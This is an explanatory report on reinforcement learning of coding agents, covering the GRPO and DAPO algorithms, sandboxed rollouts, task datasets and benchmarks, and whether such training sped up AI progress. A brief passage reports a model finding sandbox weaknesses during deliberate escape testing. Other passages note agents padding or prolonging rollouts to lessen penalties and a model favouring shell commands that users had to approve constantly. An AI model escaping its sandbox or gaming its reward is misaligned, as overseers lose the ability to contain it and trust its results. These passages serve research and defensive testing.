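# Reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks and the pace of AI progress since 2024

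## What is agentic reinforcement learning on software tasks, and what would a step change be?

Agentic reinforcement learning on software tasks is a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer gives a model a working copy of a software project and a task, such as fixing a bug. The model issues commands, reads the output and keeps working until it submits a solution. A program then checks the solution, usually by running tests, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

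AI companies have put growing effort into this training since 2024. Over the same period, several measures of AI capability began to climb faster. The training may have caused the acceleration, but other things changed at the same time, and testing the claim requires a baseline rate of progress for comparison.

### Pretraining, imitation and rewards

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and source code, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, including code, but pretraining never checks whether a program works. Given a bug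 report, a base model may well continue with a second bug report, because one often follows another on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning again trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions with good answers or complete records of somebody solving a programming task. The model learns to imitate these examples, which are expensive to produce for long tasks. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, note that many teams building open coding agents have relied on demonstrations from stronger models.

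Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not demonstrations of how to do the task. The model tries the same task several times, and the algorithm makes what it wrote in the better attempts more probable and what it wrote in the worse ones less probable. Training can therefore make the model more likely to produce a solution that nobody has written down, but the model has to find that solution at least occasionally, because if every attempt fails, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

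OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent product of this approach to be sold as a "reasoning model", meaning a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Long chains of thought use more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Reasoning training need not involve acting. On a maths problem, for example, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a checker compares the answer with the correct one.

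### Answering once and working as an agent

Reinforcement learning on code can take the same single-shot form. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave the model a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model wrote its reasoning and a set of edits in one pass. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted reply and otherwise between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the edits resembled the patch that the project's developers had accepted. The scoring didn't involve running any code, so a correct fix that looked different from the developers' patch could score poorly.

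An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. The scaffold is the program that supplies the model's tools and runs the loop. The environment is a sandboxed copy of a code project, together with a task, tools and a way to check the result. The work takes many steps, according to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), because a codebase may hold thousands of files and the relevant ones are rarely identified in advance, so the agent has to find them.

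*SWE-Master* (2026) sorts an agent's commands into navigation (listing and changing directories), editing, and execution (running tests, for instance). After each command, the environment returns text, such as a file's contents or an error log, which is added to the history the agent uses to choose its next command. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction until the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit. These limits have become large. The training runs in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allow 200 turns and 256,000 tokens of context, about as much text as a long novel.

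### One issue, from report to passing tests

Golubev and colleagues reprint a task of the kind they trained on, taken from DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had reported a counting error on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The user made a dataset of ten rows, removed one and wrote the result back with the `set_shard` function, but the `get_shape` function still reported ten rows instead of nine. The user included a short script that reproduces the fault and ended the report by remarking that the fix is "probably a simple one."

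The agent receives this text and a snapshot of DeepChem from before the repair. Standing instructions require one piece of reasoning and one command per turn, recommend reproducing the error first, and forbid changes to existing tests. A successful rollout might go like this. The agent searches for `set_shard` and opens the file that contains it, which is more than 2,000 lines long. It saves the user's script, runs it and gets the wrong answer, ten. It reads both functions and finds that `get_shape` relies on recorded sizes that `set_shard` never updates. It edits the code and runs the script again. If the output is still ten, the edit was wrong and the agent has to revise it, using evidence that a model answering in one pass never gets. If the output is nine, it deletes the script and submits.

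The grading program then runs a test that the agent had no access to. The test builds a ten-row dataset, trims it and checks that the answer is nine. It fails on the old code and passes on properly repaired code. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and this single number at the end is called the outcome reward. DeepChem's developers fixed the problem by adding one line that sets a flag to make the library measure the stored data again, but the agent's patch doesn't have to resemble theirs to pass.

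Tasks in this format can also list tests that passed before the repair and must still pass after it, to catch patches that break other code. For the DeepChem task that list is empty, so a patch that fixed `get_shape` but broke another part of the library would have earned the full reward.

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards from multi-step rollouts in which the model acts and receives the results. The training algorithm determines how a single reward at the end of a rollout can improve dozens of separate commands.

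### Why software

Software tasks are attractive for reinforcement learning mainly because they can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI progress, calls programming and mathematics natural targets because a machine can easily verify the answers. But these checks are not always reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the library scikit-learn in which the bug report is about a setting that has no effect. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion outside the report, so an agent could fix the bug sensibly and still fail.

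Pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers propose to a project, are also abundant. Wei and colleagues collected about 11 million usable ones from 4.6 million code repositories. Far fewer come with an environment in which the code runs and the tests work reliably, which the method used by Golubev and colleagues requires. They began with 21,336 ready-made tasks and kept 7,249 after removing those with unclear descriptions, oversized changes or tests that gave different results on different runs.

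AI companies also have a financial incentive to improve coding agents. Companies pay for software work, and AI companies do a lot of it themselves, so a better coding agent is both a product and a tool for building the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026. That figure is based on list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own agents, so it is a better measure of how much researchers use the agents than of how much value they get from them.

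### Three yardsticks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, graded with hidden tests as just described. OpenAI and the team behind the older SWE-bench selected the issues after 93 software developers had screened a larger pool for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Despite this screening, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed". Scores are usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

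METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Task length here means how long the humans take, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

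The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model, along with a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale. The calculation does not use compute or release dates.

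### What would count as a step change

The causal question is whether AI capabilities would have risen more slowly since 2024 if developers had not trained models on multi-step software tasks. Nobody can observe the alternative, in which the same companies used the same chips and engineers for something else. The question is also narrower than whether reinforcement learning helped, because reinforcement learning includes training on maths answers as well as on software tasks such as fixing DeepChem bugs. Epoch AI points out that heavier use of reinforcement learning, growing inference compute and the arrival of reasoning models all fell within the same few months.

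A step change can be a jump in level or a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose capability used to follow the line $a + bt$. After some date $t_0$ it might follow

$$a + bt + J + d\,(t - t_0),$$

where $J$ is a one-off jump and $d$ a change in slope. A technique that adds a fixed bonus to every later model gives a positive $J$ and leaves $d$ at zero. For $d$ to stay positive, something has to keep improving faster than it used to.

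A burst of fast progress can look like a lasting change in the growth rate but turn out to be a one-time jump. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a case where time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then return to their older pace of doubling every seven months. They end up about ten times longer than they would have been, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate, and keep that lead without extending it. The post considers something like this likely because reinforcement learning can grow very quickly only while it uses a small share of compute. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can multiply that spending by ten while adding only 9% to the total budget. If the share is already 30%, a tenfold increase would take three times the entire original budget.

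Slopes also depend on the scale. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve that keeps getting steeper on an ordinary one. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This problem weakens evidence of gentle curvature more than evidence of an abrupt break, since a smooth change of scale can straighten a gradual curve but can't remove a jump or a corner. With only a few leading models a year, though, a corner and a curve can be hard to tell apart.

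A step change means progress beyond what "ordinary scaling" would have brought, but people use "ordinary scaling" to mean at least three different baselines.

Most strictly, it means the gains to expect if pretraining compute and data keep growing at their historical rate. Anything that reinforcement learning adds to a base model then counts as extra. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* takes this approach, estimating how much more pretraining compute an older model would have needed to match its reasoning successor. The central estimate was about ten times as much, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold, although the reasoning training had probably increased total training compute by less than 20%. Longer thinking at run time accounted for perhaps half of the gain in the one case where Epoch AI could separate its effect from that of training.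 The tests were maths and science questions, so the estimate is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of what agentic training on software does.

A second usage counts training compute of any kind. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, especially for agentic rollouts, so to count as a step change it has to achieve more than the same compute would have in pretraining. METR's investigators had this baseline in mind when they studied Anthropic in 2026. In the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. They gave most of the credit to AI assistance in research, which shows that progress can grow faster than compute for reasons other than a new training method.

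The phrase can also mean that the earlier trend continues. This is the most demanding baseline, because that trend already includes years of improvements in method as well as bigger computers. Staying on it may always have required a new idea every year or two, and reinforcement learning may have been the latest. In that case, reinforcement learning could have been indispensable without changing the trend.

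A hypothetical example shows how much the verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 20 on reinforcement learning, and the resulting model performs as well as one trained with 1,000 units of pretraining alone. Compared with pretraining growth, that is a tenfold gain. Compared with total compute, it is still more than eightfold, because the developer used 120 units to match 1,000. If the reinforcement learning instead takes 900 units and final performance is the same, the gain over the base model is still tenfold, but there is no gain relative to total compute. Either model would be exactly on the existing trend if it arrived a year after a predecessor equivalent to 100 units, and if bigger runs and better methods had together been delivering a tenfold improvement every year.

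## How does the training work, step by step?

A training run consists of hundreds of steps. In each step, the system picks a batch of tasks, has the current model attempt each one several times, scores the attempts and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch.

### Collecting and scoring rollouts

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a training run whose code, data and logs are public. Each step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task, or 512 in all. Every rollout needs its own sandbox, in this case a Docker container with the project's files and software, so that one agent's edits can't affect another's tests. The team was running several experiments at once, and the thousands of containers crashed the Docker software that managed them. The team then switched to Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across many machines.

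A sandbox also has to keep the agent from escaping. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, regularly tests this during training by having the model try to escape. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that the model found new weaknesses in the sandbox four times during one run, even though the researchers had already attacked it themselves to look for holes. The system alerted them each time.

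Together AI scored each rollout 1 or 0, as in the DeepChem example, but ran only some of the tests and counted a patch as failed if the tests took more than five minutes. The official SWE-bench grading allows 30 minutes, which is too long to wait for every patch during training. A whole step is quick with enough hardware. *RL at 1T Scale*, by Prime Intellect, a company that publishes open training software, reports steps of under five minutes for the large open model GLM-5, with 256 rollouts of up to 131,000 tokens each, on 28 servers of Nvidia H200 chips.

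### The policy gradient

The trainer now has the text and score of each rollout. It must use these to adjust billions of parameters so that the average score goes up. Tests return only pass or fail, so the trainer can't directly differentiate the score with respect to a parameter.

Policy-gradient methods get around this by changing the probability of what the model wrote. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the token $y_t$ after the history $h_t$. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. If $R(\tau)$ is the reward for a rollout $\tau$, the aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, and its gradient is

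$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The formula works because the probability of a rollout is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's replies. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The trainer therefore needs only the tokens, their probabilities and the score, without any description of how DeepChem or a test suite works. It leaves error logs and file contents out of the sum because the model didn't write them.

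With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula makes everything in a passing rollout more likely and makes no update from failed ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score for that task, makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, which is positive for attempts that scored above the baseline and negative for those below it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial rollout. The critic requires extra computation and must also be trained during the run.

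### Comparing attempts at the same task

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), at first for training on maths. It replaces the critic with a comparison among several attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

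Suppose eight agents attempt the DeepChem bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The trainer applies each rollout's advantage to every token in it. The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

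If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing time spent on that group. For a task the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with a signal | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
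| 1% | 8% | about 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 25% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 |

A model that solves 1% of its tasks thus needs more than ten times as many rollouts per useful group as one that solves 25%. This is one reason agentic reinforcement learning was unattractive before pretrained models could fix at least some real bugs. The table also overstates how often groups are useful in practice, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. A model that averages 25% might always solve a quarter of its tasks and never solve the others, in which case no group would provide a signal.

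Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Agent-RLVR* that agents fail multi-step tasks too often for ordinary training with rewards. They let the agent try again with help, such as a plan or comments on its errors, and train on the guided attempts. Golubev and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model before starting reinforcement learning. Their starting model solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified and often wrote commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed and trained the model to imitate them, leaving out the turns that had caused format errors. This raised its score to about 20%.

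The set of useful tasks also changes as the model improves. Halfway through training, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks that the model had never solved and those it solved more than about two thirds of the time.

### Clipping, and what later work changed

Rollouts are expensive, so the trainer often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the text. The trainer keeps track of this with the ratio

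$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})},$$

the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated it. GRPO then maximises the clipped objective that it took over from PPO:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right].$$

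Here $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, if it came from a successful rollout, or fallen by 20%, if it came from a failed one. This keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from moving the model very far. DeepSeek's version also had a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

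Most teams that train software agents have changed this recipe. Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%, so the probability of unusual but successful choices grows very slowly. DAPO also discards groups without a signal and penalises overlong rollouts. Golubev and colleagues measured length in steps. Their penalty starts at a threshold and reaches 1 at the step limit, so a correct patch submitted at the limit earns nothing.

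DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in the batch, whereas GRPO gives each rollout the same weight. Under GRPO, a token in a 50,000-token rollout counts one-fiftieth as much as a token in a 1,000-token rollout, so a failing agent can reduce the penalty on each token by writing more. Together AI instead divided by a constant, the maximum context length, which also removes the advantage of padding a wrong answer.

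Together AI dropped the division by the standard deviation as well. This division can make trivial differences look important, although it looks harmless in the DeepChem example. For example, if all eight rollouts in a group pass but one loses 0.1 for being slow, the division gives the slow one an advantage of −2.65, exactly what it would get if it were the only failure. Without the division, it gets −0.09.

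Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) credits more stable training to a baseline that weights rewards by rollout length. Suppose that the two successes in a group of eight are each 20,000 tokens long and the six failures are each 60,000. If every token counts equally, the ordinary baseline of 0.25 makes the total downward push three times as strong as the upward push. The length-weighted baseline is 0.1, which makes the two pushes equal.

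It's hard to say how much any one of these changes matters for software agents. Together AI's published comparison of its modified algorithm with plain GRPO used FrozenLake, a small grid game. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, warn that a new algorithm can look good because nobody tuned the method it was compared with. They use CISPO, which keeps every token in the update but caps the weight each token can get from its ratio, in their case at 2.

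### One reward for hundreds of actions

A rollout may contain 200 commands, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If an agent on the DeepChem task spends 20 turns reading the wrong file, then finds the bug and fixes it, training reinforces the 20 wasted turns as strongly as the fix. If another agent does everything right until it makes a typo in its last edit, training discourages the correct steps along with the typo.

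Averaging over many rollouts eventually solves this, because useful commands turn up more often in successes than in failures, but it takes a lot of data. If a command raised the chance of passing from 20% to 30%, it would take about 150 rollouts with the command and 150 without it before the difference was twice as large as the statistical noise. Golubev and colleagues list this as a fundamental problem of the method and suggest rewards for partial progress, a critic that judges individual steps, or several rollouts that branch from the same halfway point.

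*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards partial progress. Whenever the agent changes the code, the system repeats the change in a second sandbox and runs the checks there while the agent carries on, which avoids most of the waiting time. An action gains credit when it raises a running measure of progress, called a potential, and loses credit when it lowers it, so an agent can't gain credit overall by breaking a test and then repairing it. The method adds this milestone credit to the advantage from the final outcome.

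Shared credit can also teach the model bad habits that have nothing to do with the task. When a model writes a malformed command, the scaffold may return a hint and let it try again. Liu and colleagues note that if the rollout then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command along with the rest. They ended rollouts at the first malformed command they detected, with a reward of zero, but missed some because the software that reads the model's commands repairs many of them without reporting it. Six of the 13 kinds of malformed turn they tried passed their first check, so they had to inspect the raw tokens as well.

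Teams disagree about how to treat rollouts that run out of time, steps or context. Together AI leaves them out of the update. An agent may stumble on a correct patch without noticing and go on editing random files, and reinforcing that behaviour can make training collapse. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, leaving these rollouts out prevented or delayed the collapse. But Golubev and colleagues found that many of their overlong rollouts came from agents stuck in a loop, and that without these negative examples the model never learned to stop looping. Liu and colleagues keep such rollouts in the update and score them zero, even if the code is correct, which seems to deal with both problems.

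### Histories that outgrow the context window

A long test log can add thousands of tokens to an agent's history, and eventually the history no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The simplest remedy is a larger context window. Golubev and colleagues trained first with 65,000 tokens, until progress levelled off, and then with 131,000 tokens and twice as many turns. For the longer rollouts, they also had to lower the upper clipping limit and use fewer tasks per step. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach with no fixed limit on rollout length, which Cognition calls self-compaction. The model learns to summarize its working state and continue from the summary. Leaving out an important fact makes the rollout more likely to fail, so the outcome reward can train the model to write good summaries.

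### Slow rollouts and outdated weights

One agent may fix a bug in two minutes while another needs an hour for a different task. In synchronous training, which Golubev and colleagues used, the update can't start until the slowest rollout has finished, so expensive GPUs sit idle. Asynchronous training keeps them busy by having some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the model whenever enough rollouts are ready. The first group receives the new parameters while its agents are still working.

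*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for Cognition's SWE-1.6 on thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips, with about a hundred times the compute of the previous model, SWE-1.5. Both models started from the same pretrained model. The main design decision was how to divide the chips between generating rollouts and training. The trainer has to wait if too few chips generate rollouts, and finished rollouts pile up and go out of date if too many do.

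The best split makes both stages equally fast. Let $s_{\text{roll}}$ be the number of tokens per second that one GPU generates, $s_{\text{train}}$ the number that one GPU can process in training, and $r$ the number of tokens an agent reads for each token it writes. The trainer has to process the text the agent read as well as the text it wrote, so the balance is at

$$\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{roll}}} = (1+r)\,\frac{s_{\text{roll}}}{s_{\text{train}}}.$$

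As a made-up example, suppose that an agent reads two tokens for each one it writes, and that a GPU can generate 1,000 tokens a second or train on 6,000. Training then needs half as many GPUs as rollouts, so a cluster of 96 should use 64 for rollouts and 32 for training. Baronio and colleagues also estimate staleness, the number of updates between the start of a rollout and its use in training. It is roughly the number of rollouts in progress divided by the number each update uses. If each of the 64 GPUs runs 16 rollouts at once and an update uses 512, the rollouts are about two updates old.

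Other changes made generation itself faster. Cognition ran the rollouts with 4-bit numbers, which gave two to three times the throughput of the usual 8- or 16-bit formats. It also sent every request from one rollout to the same chips, so those chips could reuse their stored calculations for the earlier part of the history. Altogether, a training step at the same batch size took a sixth as long as it had three months earlier.

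These speedups make training less accurate. Policy-gradient algorithms are designed to learn from recently generated samples, as Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*. In asynchronous training, the samples are always a little old, and a long rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. Low-precision arithmetic also causes the chips that generate a token and the chips that train on it to compute slightly different probabilities for it. The ratio $\rho$ can correct for these differences only if both probabilities are right.

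An update to Golubev and colleagues' generation software unexpectedly turned on a filter that stops the model from choosing very unlikely tokens. Test scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten training steps. The model was now sampling from a filtered distribution, while the trainer computed its ratios for the unfiltered one. Performance recovered once they turned the filter off.

Liu and colleagues discard any rollout that is more than four updates old, and they found that much of the staleness came from poor scheduling. Their system, like Cognition's, kept each rollout on one inference engine, but it ignored how busy the engine was. At one point a single engine was handling 186 requests while the others had eight each. GRPO makes such delays worse because it can't compute advantages until the last rollout in the group has finished, so one slow rollout can make seven good ones too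 old to use. When they sent each new group to the least busy engine and limited the load on each, discarded rollouts fell from 27 per update to 0.8, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6.

They also delete the stored calculations for a rollout every time the parameters change, and recompute them with the new model. This takes time, but the old values noticeably shifted their model's next-token probabilities. Cognition worried less about old data when training SWE-1.6. Baronio and colleagues write that improvements to their algorithm let them ignore staleness when they divide up the chips. The two teams used very different models, so both may be right about their own systems.

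*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* replaces groups with a single rollout per task, so no attempt has to wait for seven others. It brings back a critic to supply the baseline and strictly limits the ratio in both directions. Training remained stable for 1,000 steps. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) mentions FlashReinforce, a related method that works without a critic.

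Asynchronous training also allows the chips to be in different places. For SWE-1.7, the successor to SWE-1.6, Pan and colleagues used clusters on three continents. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, adds that Cognition compressed the parameter updates before sending them between data centres, and that hardware failed so often that the whole system had to tolerate failures.

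### Longer rollouts than anyone needs

The outcome reward does not depend on how long the agent takes, and more checking often helps on hard tasks, so the preview version of SWE-1.6 learned to think longer and take more turns. It also spent too long on simple problems, checked its work too much and sometimes repeated the same reasoning in a loop. Baronio and colleagues noticed that it tended to use shell commands rather than the search tools they had given it, since shell commands can do more. Users had to approve those commands by hand, sometimes every 10 or 20 seconds.

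Cognition then trained the model again from the same starting point, with a penalty for length. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without the penalty. With it, the number of turns stayed flat during training and the model solved about the same share of tasks, so much of the extra length had been unnecessary.

For SWE-2, Cognition made the penalty proportional to the cost of the rollout. The reward is $R = S - \lambda_e C$, where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the rollout, and $\lambda_e$ depends on how much effort the user has asked for. At low-effort settings $\lambda_e$ is larger, so the model learns to stop early, while high-effort settings let it keep looking. One run trains all the settings.

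Cognition reports that the average rollout length used to swing during training, which often made training unstable. After changing the algorithm to dampen these swings, the company could train SWE-2.1 on tasks that took from a few minutes to many hours.

### Loss of variety

GRPO learns from differences between attempts, but training tends to make the attempts more alike. Researchers measure the variety in a model's choices by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. If entropy collapses, the eight agents on a task do much the same thing and tend to pass or fail together, which leaves no differences to learn from. Pan and colleagues describe strong models that stopped exploring and whose rewards levelled off within a few hundred steps.

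They trace part of the problem to very unlikely tokens. Suppose that the model has three options with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. It happens to pick the third, goes off track and fails. The update moves the three options' scores (the logits, from which the model computes its probabilities) in proportion to

$$A\,(-p_1,\ -p_2,\ p_1+p_2).$$

With an advantage of −0.58, the third score reasonably falls by 0.57 units, but the first rises by 0.35 and the second by only 0.23. This widens the first option's lead over the second, although the model tried neither. Over many thousands of such updates, the leading option leaves little probability for the others.

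SWE-1.7's training used top-p sampling to address this problem. Top-p sampling restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, so the model rarely goes off track in this way. A similar filter spoiled the run by Golubev and colleagues. They attributed the damage to a mismatch between sampling and training, so filtering should be safe if the trainer also calculates with the filtered probabilities.

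Raising the upper clipping limit also helps, since it lets the probability of unusual choices increase faster when they work. A direct entropy bonus is riskier. When Together AI tried one, entropy rose exponentially until training collapsed.

### Keeping what the model has learned

Liu and colleagues devised a simple test of whether all these parts work together. They picked 160 tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, could already solve at least once in four attempts, and trained it only on those tasks for many rounds. If the training system is sound, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them every time.

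Two public recipes failed the test after reaching a success rate of about 70%. The asynchronous one collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. The synchronous one fell from 70% to 36% within two updates before recovering, according to *Arctic-SWE*, Snowflake's own summary of the research. Giving zero reward to invalid turns and exhausted budgets raised the plateau to 74.5%, but that run began to collapse at the forty-second pass. Checking the raw tokens prevented the collapse and held the rate at around 80%. The rate reached 95.8% and stayed there only after the team also fixed the scheduling, the stored calculations and the numerical mismatch. The original asynchronous recipe still collapsed when the team added only those system fixes.

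A simple model shows why such leaks matter in a normal run. If the model learns unsolved tasks at a rate $g$ and loses solved ones at a rate $d$, its success rate on tasks within its reach settles at $g/(g+d)$. With 9% learned and 1% lost in each round, it never gets past 90%, even with more training or more data, because the losses continue. When an experiment finds a small benefit from reinforcement learning, a faulty training system may therefore be the cause, and part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026 may have come from repairing such faults. Liu and colleagues write that none of their fixes was new.

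## Where do the tasks and rewards come from, and which models were trained on them?

Most training tasks come from the public history of open-source projects. When a programmer fixes a bug on GitHub, the site keeps the bug report, the code before and after the fix, and often a new test written with it. A developer makes an environment by restoring the project to its state before the fix, hiding the test, and getting the old code to run, which is the hard part.

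### From pull request to environment

For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built one of the largest open collections of tasks, covering 20 programming languages. They began with 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, and 806,000 of those also had a linked issue that could serve as the task description. The team then dropped most repositories with few stars or few closed issues, because setting up a project takes as much work whether it yields one task or hundreds. That left 584,000 candidates.

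Badertdinov and colleagues split each pull request by file name into a test patch and a solution patch. They then used a language-model agent to rebuild each project's dependencies. This can be difficult because an old project may need a particular compiler version or a system library that isn't listed in its instructions. The agent tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again. It does this once per repository, and all the tasks from that repository use the same installation steps. Only about a fifth of the repositories worked after a single attempt. In a trial on 103 tasks with known correct setups, a fixed three-step procedure succeeded 12% of the time and the best agent 27%. Given ten attempts, the agent succeeded at least once on 63% of the tasks, so more computing time would recover many of the projects that failed in the main run.

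The system then runs the project's full test suite twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the human-written fix as well. It keeps the task if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. This removes changes that no test can detect and projects that never ran properly, which left 41,349 tasks. A check for vague issues cut the number to 33,049, and three repeat runs, meant to catch tests that pass or fail at random, cut it to 32,079, or about one usable task for every 920 pull requests.

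Even so, the setup agent cost only about $1,900 at commercial prices, or six cents per finished task. Building and testing the containers took 26,400 hours of machine time, or roughly 50 minutes per finished task.

The check for vague issues is the weakest stage. Three language models read each issue, and any of them can reject it. The team tested its prompts on 1,699 issues that people had already rated. With the prompt the team chose, a single model found only about a tenth of the vague issues, though 83% of the issues it flagged were vague. Using three models will catch more, but many vague issues must still get through.

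Other flaws appear only when agents attempt the tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven strong models on 300 tasks and found tests that required a function name the issue never mentioned, and issues that relied on web pages the agent might not be able to open. They used these findings to label the whole collection. In a check on 60 tasks, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean ones and 6% of the flagged ones within three attempts.

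Which tasks are too easy depends on the model, so they can't be identified in advance. Golubev and colleagues therefore removed them during training, once their agent was solving them reliably.

### Open collections and planted bugs

SWE-Gym was one of the first open collections of tasks built for training rather than evaluation. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which describes a later training method, reports that SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks and compares it with two successors that generate tasks automatically, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. R2E-Gym has more than 8,000 tasks and, according to Cui and colleagues, also generates the tests automatically. SWE-smith creates tasks by planting bugs in working projects to make their tests fail.

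| Collection | Tasks | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Real GitHub issues in Python projects |
| R2E-Gym | over 8,000 | Generated tasks and tests |
| SWE-smith | about 50,000, from 128 repositories | Bugs planted in working code |
| SWE-rebench V2, main set | 32,079, from 3,617 repositories | Real issues in 20 languages |
| SWE-rebench V2, extra set | over 120,000 | Pull requests, with task descriptions written by a model |

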